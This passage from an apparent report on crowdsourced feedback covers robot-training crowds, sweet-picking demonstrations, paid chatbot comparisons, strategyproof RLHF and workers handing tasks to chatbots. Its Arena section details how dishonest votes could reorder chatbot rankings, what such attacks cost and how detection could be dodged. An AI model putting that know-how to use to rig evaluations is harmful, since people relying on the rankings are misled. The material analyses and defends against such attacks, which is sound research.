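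One weakness of the formula is that it counts votes but ignores what share are positive. If "be a robot" gets 5 "yes" votes in the first half and 50 in the second because more people are watching, the command scores 45 even though the robots have learned nothing. A group could also promote a command by voting "no" at first and "yes" later.

The user score has a different weakness. A person who suggests "be a robot" could collect many "yes" votes from others even if the command scores badly, unless the calculation adjusts for easy commands. Two friends could also back each other's commands and then approve of whatever the robots do.

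Mahoor and colleagues describe a simpler user score, which gave people one point for every command or judgement they entered. The rule was easy to understand, but a careless vote earned as much as a considered one.

The team checked for careless voting by training programs to predict the votes from each robot's movements, then testing them on votes shuffled at random. If viewers had clicked without looking, shuffling would have made no difference. For seven of the eight body types tested, the predictions were significantly better for the original votes, though the errors were still fairly large. The test can rule out that everyone voted at random, but not that some people did. It also covered only two commands, "move" and "stop".

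Some viewers plainly made an effort. When a blue robot received the command "run", one viewer voted "no" and explained that it was walking. Another, who had voted "yes", replied, "thats how i run". Both had evidently watched the robot.

The "like" button was a clever addition. A robot that jumps when the command is "do not jump" has disobeyed, but viewers may find it funny and want to keep it. Likes lowered a robot's chance of deletion, so viewers could try to save a funny one without claiming that it had obeyed.

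The team also tried to keep viewers interested by introducing a new silver robot every hour and telling them they could be the first to train it. A separate program bred these robots to respond differently to different commands, because the robots that evolved from the crowd's votes hadn't produced enough interesting behaviour.

None of this made the robots obey more commands over time. Mahoor and colleagues mainly blame forgetting. The crowd kept changing what it wanted, so a population that had evolved to obey one command would probably have died out under the next. The robots' simple controllers, which had a single input for all commands, may have contributed. An honest crowd can therefore still train robots poorly if its members each teach something different.

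The project also policed behaviour in the chat. Anyone who abused the site or other users faced a ban on the first offence, and the researchers took turns answering questions during weekday hours. A ban can stop insults, but it doesn't prevent polite users from voting for the wrong robot.

### Two million evaluations, few of them judged

In the 2019–2020 run, viewers saw two robots at once and typed the colour of the one that better obeyed the command. Each answer counted as a positive vote for that robot and a negative vote for the other. If one robot had more positive and fewer negative votes than another, either a slightly altered copy of the first or an entirely new robot replaced the second.

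Of the 1,058 people who typed in the chat, 827 judged at least one robot. The stream showed more than two million evaluations, but only 28,409, about 1.2%, received any judgement. The median user gave six judgements and the average was 38. One person gave 3,963, roughly a tenth of all judgements.

The evaluations that received judgements averaged little more than one each, so a careless vote usually went unopposed. If both robots were new, a single vote was enough to delete one of them. The most active user, who may have been the project's most devoted trainer or someone idly typing colours, had a large influence on which robots survived.

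Viewers could also make a command more likely to be chosen by repeating it. The chance that the robots would receive a command was proportional to the number of times viewers had proposed it, and the published formula contains no limit per person. A viewer who typed "clapping" 50 times would have had the same effect as 50 viewers who each typed it once. The most popular commands were ordinary ones, such as walking, jumping and running, so nobody seems to have made the robots spend most of their time on absurd ones.

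Viewers earned points for judging robots, whichever robot they chose. They could spend the points on new surroundings for the robots, but very rarely did. Either the reward didn't appeal to them or most people left before they had earned enough.

The evidence that the robots improved is weak. Matthews and Bongard compared the number of generations a robot's family had survived with its average rating:

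average rating = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

The rank correlation was 0.126, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Almost 60% of first-generation robots received only negative votes, compared with about 40% of those whose families had survived at least three generations. This suggests that evolution did slightly better than generating robots at random.

There was also some evidence that the crowd judged similar commands consistently. If "dance" and "dancing" mean nearly the same, the robot that wins at one should usually win at the other. Matthews and Bongard compared how similar two commands were in meaning with how often the crowd chose the same winner between two robots for both commands. They found no relationship across all pairs of commands, but a correlation of 0.247 among the pairs with the most votes. Most pairs had too few votes to show a pattern,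 and Matthews and Bongard give noise in the data as one possible explanation for the difference.

In a similar comparison, only one of the six largest robot families showed this kind of consistency. Matthews and Bongard think body shape may be responsible, but warn that different people judged different families at different times, and some may have been more honest than others. They didn't measure honesty, so they can't tell how much it mattered.

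### Robot arms and free sweets

Mirchandani and colleagues asked volunteers in a café to move two control arms by hand, and two robot arms behind plexiglass copied the movements. People in a pilot study had said they wanted to start right away without watching a video, so the researchers designed an interactive tutorial that took less than a minute.

In two weeks, 231 people recorded 817 episodes. They spent 54.2% of the time on the tasks, 9.6% on the tutorial and 36.1% on free play, such as trying to unwrap a sweet with the robot. The researchers couldn't use the free play to teach the robot the chosen tasks, though it wasn't cheating. On most days, more than two thirds of the users were new, which is encouraging for recruitment but doesn't show whether people would keep coming back once they had satisfied their curiosity.

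The researchers offered two tasks a day and compared how long people spent on each:

| Choice | Main difference | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew or Tootsie Roll, each from a bin | The sweet | 2 times as long on Hi-Chews |
| Jelly beans from a dispenser or a Hershey's Kiss from a bin | Difficulty, and the sweet | 1.5 times as long on jelly beans |
| Hi-Chew from a closed bag or from a bin | Difficulty | 4.18 times as long on the bag |

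The Hi-Chew result is good evidence that the prize matters, because the two tasks were almost equally hard and 81% of 16 people in a separate survey preferred Hi-Chews. However, the comparison used only one day's data.

The other two results are harder to interpret. Mirchandani and colleagues think people spent longer on the difficult tasks because these were more interesting, which is plausible, since 62% in the survey preferred the Hershey's Kiss to the jelly beans. But the study measured time, and harder tasks take longer. If opening the bag takes four times as long as picking a sweet from the bin, people who try both tasks equally often will spend four times as long on the bag. Difficult tasks also earned 20 leaderboard points, while easy ones earned 10. Counting how often people chose each task, with equal points for both, would be a better test of interest.

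People who looked at the leaderboard recorded significantly more demonstrations, and better ones on average. Users chose whether to look, so this is only a correlation. The leaderboard may have motivated them, or people who were already keen and skilful may have wanted to see how they ranked. Showing the leaderboard to a random half of users could separate these explanations.

Anyone could also have climbed the leaderboard by claiming success every time, because the system awarded points based on users' own reports of whether each attempt had succeeded. Users' ratings of how well the robot had done what they wanted were a poor guide to recording quality too, since people who gave high ratings produced recordings that ranged from bad to excellent.

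### What a sweet rewards

It's much harder to get a sweet by faking the task, because the robot has to pick the sweet up and bring it to the opening. In the effort condition, this removes most of what visitors would save by being careless. But the prize rewards getting a sweet, while the researchers wanted the robot to learn to pick up exactly one with a smooth movement. Some visitors grabbed several at once, which got them more sweets but made the data worse. A dispenser that released one Hi-Chew at a time would have removed that temptation.

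The closed bag had a similar problem. The full task was to open the bag, take out a Hi-Chew, deliver it, close the bag and put it back in the corner. The sweet gave users a reason to do everything up to delivery, but not to close the bag. In one recording the researchers describe, the user took out a sweet but failed to close the bag before the episode ended. That person was trying to do the whole task, but someone who only wanted a Hi-Chew could have stopped earlier.

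The researchers therefore still did a lot of policing. Visitors signed in with a university ID card, which identified repeat users and made it hard to open several accounts. The team could check on the robot remotely through a camera. The most laborious task was going through the recordings by hand and rating every moment from 0 for free play to 3 for smooth work with few repeated attempts. Taking more than one sweet limited the rating to 2.

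People who did the tutorial smoothly tended to make better recordings later, so a requester could use the tutorial as a rough entry test. Assessing each recording as soon as it ends and telling the user what to improve could also reduce the work. If the leaderboard used that assessment, points would depend on the quality of the movement instead of the user's own claim.

### Whether the recordings improved the robot

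Mirchandani and colleagues then trained robots to copy the recorded movements. For each task, they compared versions trained on 30 to 100 expert demonstrations alone, on a mixture of expert and crowd recordings, and on the mixture first and then the expert demonstrations alone. They tested each version 40 times.

| Task | Experts only | Mixture | Mixture, then experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
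| Tootsie Roll | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Hershey's Kiss | 20% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hi-Chew, bin next to the bag | 20% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Jelly beans | 48.9% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Hi-Chew from the closed bag | 5.4% | 17.1% | 22.1% |

The first four rows show the robot's success rate. No robot finished either of the last two tasks, so those rows show the average share of steps completed.

Simply mixing in the crowd's recordings made the robot worse at four of the six tasks. When training ended with the expert demonstrations, the crowd's data improved results on four tasks by 5 to 20 percentage points. The smallest gain was only two more successes in 40 tests, and the slight decline with Tootsie Rolls was a difference of one test.

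The result for jelly beans is much worse. Even with expert training at the end, the robot completed 19.7% of the steps, compared with 48.9% without the crowd's recordings. Mirchandani and colleagues say people did this task in especially varied ways. A robot trained to copy many different methods may not follow any of them.

The robots also learned the visitors' habits. Some picked up several sweets, which counted as a failure. But others learned to try again after missing a sweet, which the expert demonstrations didn't show because the experts rarely missed. Removing every imperfect recording would also have removed these useful corrections.

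The crowd's recordings also helped the robot learn a new task, opening a bag of tools. After training on the visitors' attempts to open the bag of Hi-Chews and then on 50 expert demonstrations of the new task, the robot slid the bag open in 80% of tests, compared with 60% after training on the expert demonstrations alone. The researchers didn't test whether spending the same time on more expert demonstrations would have helped as much, so the results don't show which source of data is a better use of time.

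### Who sets the goal and who judges the result

These projects differ in how they split the thinking between the crowd and the people who run the system. The split affects what participants can game and who can catch them doing it.

| | Sets the goal | Works out the movements | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-Actor | Crowd, often in answer to an operator's question | Actor | Crowd, through its next vote |
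| Twitch Plays Robotics | Crowd | Evolution program | Crowd |
| RoboCrowd | Researchers | Crowd | Researchers |

In RoboCrowd, the researchers knew what a good recording looked like, so they could find the bad ones afterwards, but this took a great deal of time and would take more as the crowd grew. Twitch Plays Robotics avoided that work by letting the crowd judge the robots too, but had no independent standard for checking the judgements. Human Guided Exploration falls between the two, since the requester sets the goal and the crowd judges only the robot's progress towards it.

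Even when the crowd sets the goals, researchers can check some of the judgements. They could occasionally show a robot that leaves the ground alongside one that lies still and ask which is better at jumping. Someone who often chose the motionless robot would probably be inattentive or deliberately choosing the wrong answer. No such test exists for "be interesting", because a viewer might sincerely prefer the robot that stays still.

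## Voters who care about the outcome

Some participants gain from the result itself. Suppose a company expects first place in a chatbot ranking to bring in $50,000 of extra sales, and a thousand false votes would put it there. Each false vote is then worth $50 on average. If v stands for this gain, the effort condition becomes

a × S × (p − g) > c + v

In the first section's example, a stake of just over $1 was enough to make careful work worthwhile. With v at $50, the stake has to exceed $1,250. The requester would have to offer it to every voter, because it can't tell which ones are dishonest. Hidden checks may not catch them either, because someone who judges honestly except when her favourite chatbot appears will pass every gold question about other chatbots.

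Most fans have far less to gain from lying, because one vote among a million barely changes a ranking. Lying becomes worthwhile when someone controls many votes, or when a project has so few participants that one person's labels can change the result.

### How Arena ranks chatbots

The best-known public ranking of chatbots comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. It doesn't pay visitors, but they can use the chatbots for free.

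Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a simple win rate would ignore the strength of the opponents. Arena's ratings use the Elo scale, also used in chess, on which a chatbot rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time.

The order of the top models can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a method for finding the small set of votes whose removal would change a ranking the most. On Arena's data, removing a tiny share of the votes reordered the leading models. That is a worst case, but it means a few careless votes can decide a close contest even if nobody cheats.

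### Making false votes expensive

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could shift the ranking in a simulated copy of Arena without bot protection and similar defences. The researchers told Arena's operators in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. At the time, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking.

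Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for spotting malicious users. It also discarded votes on conversations that mentioned a model's name. After the collaboration began, it started adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs.

To compare defences, Huang and colleagues estimate what an attack would cost:

cost = number of accounts × price of an account + N × price of an action + preparation

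N is the number of prompts and votes the attack requires. If each account can make at most m of them, the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. Without defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing. Huang and colleagues estimate the total cost in that case at about $440, nearly all of it for preparation.

Logins and rate limits deter attackers only when used together. Suppose an attack takes 50,000 actions and a verified account costs 50 cents. If the site requires logins but sets no limit, the attacker needs only one account. If it sets a limit of 100 actions per account but requires no login, new accounts are free. With both, the attacker needs 500 accounts, which cost $250. If the site also asks for a phone number and this raises the price of an account to $5, the attack costs $2,500.

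Both measures also affect honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest the site could set the limit at the median number of queries per user, but then about half the honest users would reach it. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they have to identify themselves.

Another option is to make each action more expensive. CAPTCHA puzzles would add little, because commercial services solve them for a small fee. If each puzzle costs a fifth of a cent, 50,000 of them add only $100. Rejecting prompts that somebody has already used, or giving votes on them less weight, would be much more effective. The attacker would then have to repeat the preparation for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $110,000 for 50,000 actions. Of these measures, only this one would cost the company in the earlier example more than first place is worth to it. But it may fail against models whose replies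 are easy to recognise, and it would penalise honest visitors who ask a common question.

Arena can also look for unusual voters. Huang and colleagues propose a test that calculates how probable a person's series of votes would be from an honest voter. It flags the person if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters produce a series at least as improbable. As a simplified example, suppose honest visitors prefer a certain chatbot in half its contests. An honest visitor would prefer it in 16 or more contests out of 20 only 0.6% of the time, so the test would flag someone who preferred it in 16, but not someone who preferred it in 15.

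With a 1% threshold, the test flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters, and people with unusual tastes are more likely to be among them. It also misses dishonest voters who use the public ranking to make the rest of their votes look typical. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of publishing slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who followed them would stand out from voters giving their own opinions. Larger alterations made detection easier but moved models further from their correct places, which is a serious drawback for a site whose main product is a ranking.

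None of these defences stops someone who pays real people to vote from their own accounts. Huang and colleagues accept that a rich enough attacker will succeed, and aim only to make the attack expensive.

### Developers who test many versions

Developers can influence a ranking without voting. Singh and colleagues, most of them from the AI company Cohere and several universities, analysed data on two million Arena contests. They found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could choose which results to make public. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

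Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. If a model wins about half of 1,000 contests, chance typically shifts its rating by around 11 points. A developer who tests ten equally good versions and keeps the highest scorer will on average get a score about 17 points too high. With 27 versions, the excess is about 22 points. The excess shrinks after release because the new votes played no part in choosing the version. If the old votes still count, another 1,000 votes will halve it.

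In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by more than 100 points, because it used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in.

The rough calculation above supports the operators on this point. For the best of ten versions to score 100 points above the average, the ten versions' scores would typically have to differ by about 65 points, far more than chance produces over 1,000 votes. Most of the gain would then come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

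The two sides also disagreed about the study's own tests, in which two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1054. LMArena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Real differences between versions can mislead people too, because voters' favourite may not be the most useful. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the ranking. The votes for that version may all have been honest. According to the blogger Goedecke, it came second, while the version Meta released to the public came 32nd.

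Singh and colleagues also argue that large developers received too much of Arena's data, which the developers can use to train their models. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. LMArena complained that the study understated the share of models that anyone can download, which LMArena put at 40.9%. But the study's figures add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's, with 29.7% for models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for fully open-source ones.

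"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured how much Arena data helps by training a model on different amounts of it. The model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that the data would also help a model win over human voters.

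Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes in the ranking, and the operators were defending their own site. The operators said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than they had for OpenAI or xAI. But some of those tests were part of the study, and Singh and colleagues say that Cohere hadn't tested anything privately before the study.

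The study made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as updated on 30 April 2026, follows some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers can't stop the test of a public model, but they can withdraw an unreleased one, and its results stay private |
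| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or outclassed, with no quotas |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments such as more contests for new and leading ones |
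| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The policy also requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a place. If a developer tested the model anonymously before release, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which deals with lucky scores. To deal with cases like Llama 4, the policy requires a developer who wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

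But a developer can still test many versions and release the one that voters like best. The operators consider this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It also helps users to the extent that visitors' quick choices between two replies predict which model will serve them better at work.

### Yupp's paid comparisons

Yupp, which opened its website to the public in June 2025, paid people to compare chatbots. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, each prompt normally cost 50 credits. Users saw replies from different models side by side, picked the best and gave reasons. This earned them credits, which they could spend on more prompts or, after collecting 6,000, exchange for money.

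Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* reports that users got a digital scratch card after each round of feedback, usually worth between 0 and 250 credits, with 1,000 credits worth a dollar. Users could cash out at most $10 a day and $50 a month.

If every reward between 0 and 250 credits were equally likely, the average comparison would earn 7.5 cents after the cost of the prompt. Someone who spent two minutes on each comparison would make $2.25 an hour, while someone who clicked through one every 15 seconds would make $18 an hour and reach the daily limit in a little over half an hour.

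Yupp also tried to reward quality. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that better feedback earned more credits. This would help if the company could recognise better feedback, but the tester for Tom's Guide seemed to earn more after ticking more of the feedback options, which takes little thought. The amounts varied too much for the tester to be sure. That variation may also have made it harder for careless users to learn what earned the most.

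The monthly cap limited what a careless user could take from one account, but it also gave that user a reason to open a second. The 6,000-credit minimum discouraged this, since a new account would need about 80 average comparisons before its first payout.

Neither rule would deter someone who wanted a particular chatbot to top Yupp's ranking. In Huang and colleagues' cost formula, paying for votes makes the price of an action negative until the account reaches its cap, so the site would be paying its attacker.

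Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users, and several AI companies paid for its data, according to the newsletter Failory. It still announced its closure on 31 March 2026. TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching* quotes the founders, who said they "didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", partly because AI models had improved so quickly. Failory adds that people were moving from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks. These reasons are commercial, so the closure is not evidence that people gamed the payments. Figures on duplicate accounts and careless votes would be needed to judge how well the caps and rewards worked.

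### Why a median discourages exaggeration

Limits on accounts don't stop a person with one account from exaggerating. The requester can deal with this by combining the inputs differently.

Suppose five people say how long a chatbot's replies should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own preference. They prefer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the mean and the median are both 5. If the person who prefers 8 claims to prefer 10, the mean rises to 5.4, which is closer to what she wants, but the median stays at 5.

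The voter who wants 8 can't pull the median towards 8, because she is already above it. She can only move it by claiming less than the current median of 5, which makes the result worse for her. If she claims 3, for instance, the median falls to 4. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so nobody gains by misreporting their wish. Game theorists call such a rule strategyproof.

The median is still vulnerable to duplicate accounts. If the person who wants 8 opens two more accounts and claims 10 with both, the median rises to 6. A strategyproof rule therefore doesn't replace logins and other identity checks.

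### What one participant can do to a trained model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies participants who label pairs of replies and want to influence the finished model. The paper assumes that each reply has known amounts of certain features, and that each person gives every feature a weight. To find a reply's value to a person, multiply the amount of each feature by that person's weight for it and add the results. The developer estimates the weights from the labels and trains the model to give the replies with the highest average value across participants.

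Take one of their examples, scaled up to avoid fractions. Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about detail, each with a weight of 1. The model can give one of two replies:

| | Humour | Detail | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reply B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If both are honest, the developer chooses A. But Ana can label pairs as if she disliked detail and gave it a weight of −1. Reply A then seems to be worth 0 to her, so its total falls to 2, while B still scores 3. The developer therefore chooses B, which Ana prefers but which has nothing Ben wants.

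Some methods maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied person instead of the total. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same trick works on one of these methods. If Ana exaggerates how unhappy A would make her, she appears to be the least satisfied person, and the method gives her preferences the most weight.

Participants can exaggerate their preferences even though they only choose between replies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who always picks the funnier reply seems to care more about humour than someone who picks it three times out of four.

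In the worst case, one person can ruin the result for everyone else by lying. Suppose all the others mildly prefer a reply that suits them, and one person pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. That one strong claim outweighs all the mild ones. The others lose nearly everything they could have had, and the person who lied gains almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed this case for a proof, so it doesn't show how much harm a dishonest participant would usually do.

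### The price of a strategyproof rule

Preventing this kind of lying completely can be just as harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of participants.

The proof treats the training method as an election in which the possible replies are the candidates, then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if at least three candidates could win and voters may rank the candidates in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance is to let one fixed voter decide.

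That voter's choice can be very bad for the others. Suppose she values one reply at 1 and another at 0.99, while the four other people value the first at almost 0 and the second at 1. She picks the first, which gives a total value of about 1, when the second would have given 4.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to rules that involve chance.

The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the reply-length example because the voters' preferences are restricted. Someone who wants a length of 8 likes 6 better than 4, and nobody likes both 2 and 8 but dislikes 5.

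Some researchers have also designed payment rules for this problem, often modelled on auctions, that make honesty the best choice for voters. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real projects and look for a method that works without them.

### A median for every feature

Their method estimates each person's weights separately and then combines them:

1. For each participant, find the weights that best explain their labels.
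2. Work out a range of weights that are also consistent with the labels, since the estimate is uncertain.
3. Take the median weight of each feature across participants. Doing this for every combination of weights within the ranges gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each way the model could behave, calculate its value under the least favourable of these medians. Choose the behaviour for which this value is highest.

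Taking a separate median for each feature isn't enough to make the method strategyproof. In a three-person version of the example with replies A and B, Ana gives humour a weight of 3 and detail a weight of 1, Ben gives them 1 and 2, and Cleo gives them 1 and 0. The median weight is 1 for both features, so A scores 4, B scores 3 and the developer chooses A. Ana would rather have B, which is worth 9 to her, compared with 8 for A. If she pretends not to care about detail, its median weight falls to 0. A then scores 2 and B still scores 3, so the developer chooses B.

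The lie works because the model can't be very funny and detailed at once. Ana gives up some detail, which she likes, to get more humour, which she likes better. She couldn't make this trade if the model varied on only one scale.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such trades by assuming that the model can set each feature independently. In the example, it could then offer 3 units of humour and 2 of detail together, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Under this assumption, the method is strategyproof given perfect information about the weights. In real replies, though, features often conflict; a detailed answer, for example, is seldom the shortest.

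Under this assumption, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If the median weight is positive, the model gives as much of the feature as it can, and if it's negative, as little as it can. How strongly people feel makes no difference, which removes the reward for exaggeration but also discards useful information. Suppose three people in five mildly want less humour, with a weight of −1, and the other two strongly want more, with a weight of 3. The average weight is 0.6, so adding humour would raise the total value, but the median is −1, so the model gives as little humour as it can.

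Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with enough participants and labels, the method approaches the best average result. Their argument relies on the median getting close to the average as the crowd grows. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but in a crowd divided like the one above, the gap between the median and the average remains however many people take part.

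With a limited number of labels, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an error in the estimates can give a median the wrong sign. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Each feature that matters must also differ in at least some of the pairs, because if no pair differs in humour, it's impossible to tell from the labels who wants more of it.

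The guarantee weakens as the group grows unless each participant provides more labels. The part of the possible loss that comes from uncertain estimates is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of participants and n is the number of labels from each. To keep it constant, a project that goes from 10 participants to 20 needs four times as many labels from each, and eight times as many in total. The guarantee therefore suits a small panel whose members label thousands of pairs each. In a crowd like the one that judged robots on Twitch, where the median participant gave six judgements, the estimates of each person's weights would be too uncertain for the guarantee to be of much use.

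## Workers who pass their tasks to a language model

Workers who don't want to read a task can paste it into a chatbot instead of clicking at random. This takes seconds, and the answer is fluent and often correct. That raises g, the accuracy of a careless answer in the effort condition. In the first section's example, careful workers were right 90% of the time (p = 0.9). If a chatbot is right 85% of the time, p − g falls from 0.4 to 0.05, and the stake has to exceed $8 instead of $1. Chatbots also weaken screening. The test that requires at least eight right answers out of ten passes only 5.5% of guessers, but it would pass 82% of workers who copy from this chatbot.

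A chatbot can also answer the extra questions meant to make faking more work, which raises c again. Once the chatbot is as accurate as a careful worker, p − g is zero, so no stake is large enough to deter faking.

### When AI help is acceptable

Whether it matters that workers use a language model depends on what the requester wants. Someone who needs printed receipts typed out loses no quality if a chatbot does it as well as a person, though they could save money by running the model themselves. But a requester who wants to know which reply people prefer, or whether a joke offends them, needs human judgements, and a chatbot's answer doesn't measure those, however sensible it looks. A developer who trains a reward model on such answers is training it on a chatbot's preferences instead of people's.

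In many cases, workers use a language model for only part of a task. For example, a worker might choose a reply herself and ask a chatbot to tidy up her explanation. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes full delegation from partial mediation, and treats AI help as most damaging when it shapes how people arrive at a response rather than just how they word it.

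Requesters can cause the same problem by supplying the AI themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label subjective material. Those who saw a language model's suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used those labels to grade language models, the models' scores rose. A requester who relied on those scores would overestimate how well the model matches people's own judgment, because the labels partly reflect the model's suggestions.

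### How common it is

Early estimates of how many workers use language models were high. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and a program that recognises AI text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Within weeks, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same kind of task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used one. A chatbot can easily write summaries that take people a lot of work, so these figures are weak evidence about other tasks.

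Later estimates vary even more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, report on surveys about drones and privacy from July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in answers, or who said they had used AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both samples had approval rates above 98%. Each sample had only about 50 people, and 40.8% of those on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised groups may account for much of the difference. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes one laboratory that saw evident AI answers, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", in up to 45% of submissions.

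The best evidence comes from workers' chatbot histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) persuaded 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their conversations and work records. They checked the conversations against 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over time. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

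These results could be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't see. Workers who cheated heavily may also have been less willing to share their records, though people who refused used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. The results could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does. They come from one platform with a good reputation and mostly cover research studies. They don't measure how often people who label data for AI companies pass their tasks to a language model.

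It is also unclear how many participants are software agents that complete whole studies unattended. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But Sehgal and colleagues cite a figure of at most 1% on most platforms, from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the researchers behind the lower estimate work for Prolific. Both estimates could be roughly right if many of those who failed the tests were people copying from a chatbot.

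The risk of losing pay can't explain why assistance was so rare in the shared histories. Requesters approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. On a $2 task, that difference lowers a worker's expected pay by a fifth of a cent. Sehgal and colleagues also found 60 assisted submissions to tasks whose instructions visibly banned AI, and the workers were paid for all 60. Most workers were presumably honest, or found that a chatbot didn't save them any effort. Clicking on a seven-point scale is quicker than pasting the question into a chatbot. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, which fits the second explanation and suggests that it may also be more common in jobs that involve comparing two long replies.

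### Requests, warnings and obstacles

In a second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether requesters could prevent AI use. They divided 720 workers among nine versions of the summarising task. Some versions asked workers to use their own words, and others told them not to use a language model. Some made copying harder. The table shows the estimated share of summaries that came from AI.

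| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut AI use by over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect on its own. Workers who received no request still used AI, even though they had read that the researchers would inspect some summaries by hand. Inspecting for quality doesn't deter workers whose chatbot writes better summaries than most people do. The AI summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, and were much more alike.

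The direct request lowered keyword retention by 6.2% among the summaries that seemed to be human. It may have led people who dislike summarising to write their own summaries, which they did badly. Even so, a requester who wants to know how people summarise gets better data from a bad human summary than from a good artificial one.

Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI and to promise that they wouldn't. The number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead. Their estimate of AI use fell from 83.7% to at least 27.5%, although they had to use a different detection method. Almost 30% of participants still gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had disabled the script that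 blocked pasting.

Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do, because banning pasting stops some AI use but also removes the best evidence of the rest. They don't recommend looking for unusually fast workers, since suspected AI users took no less time than the others.

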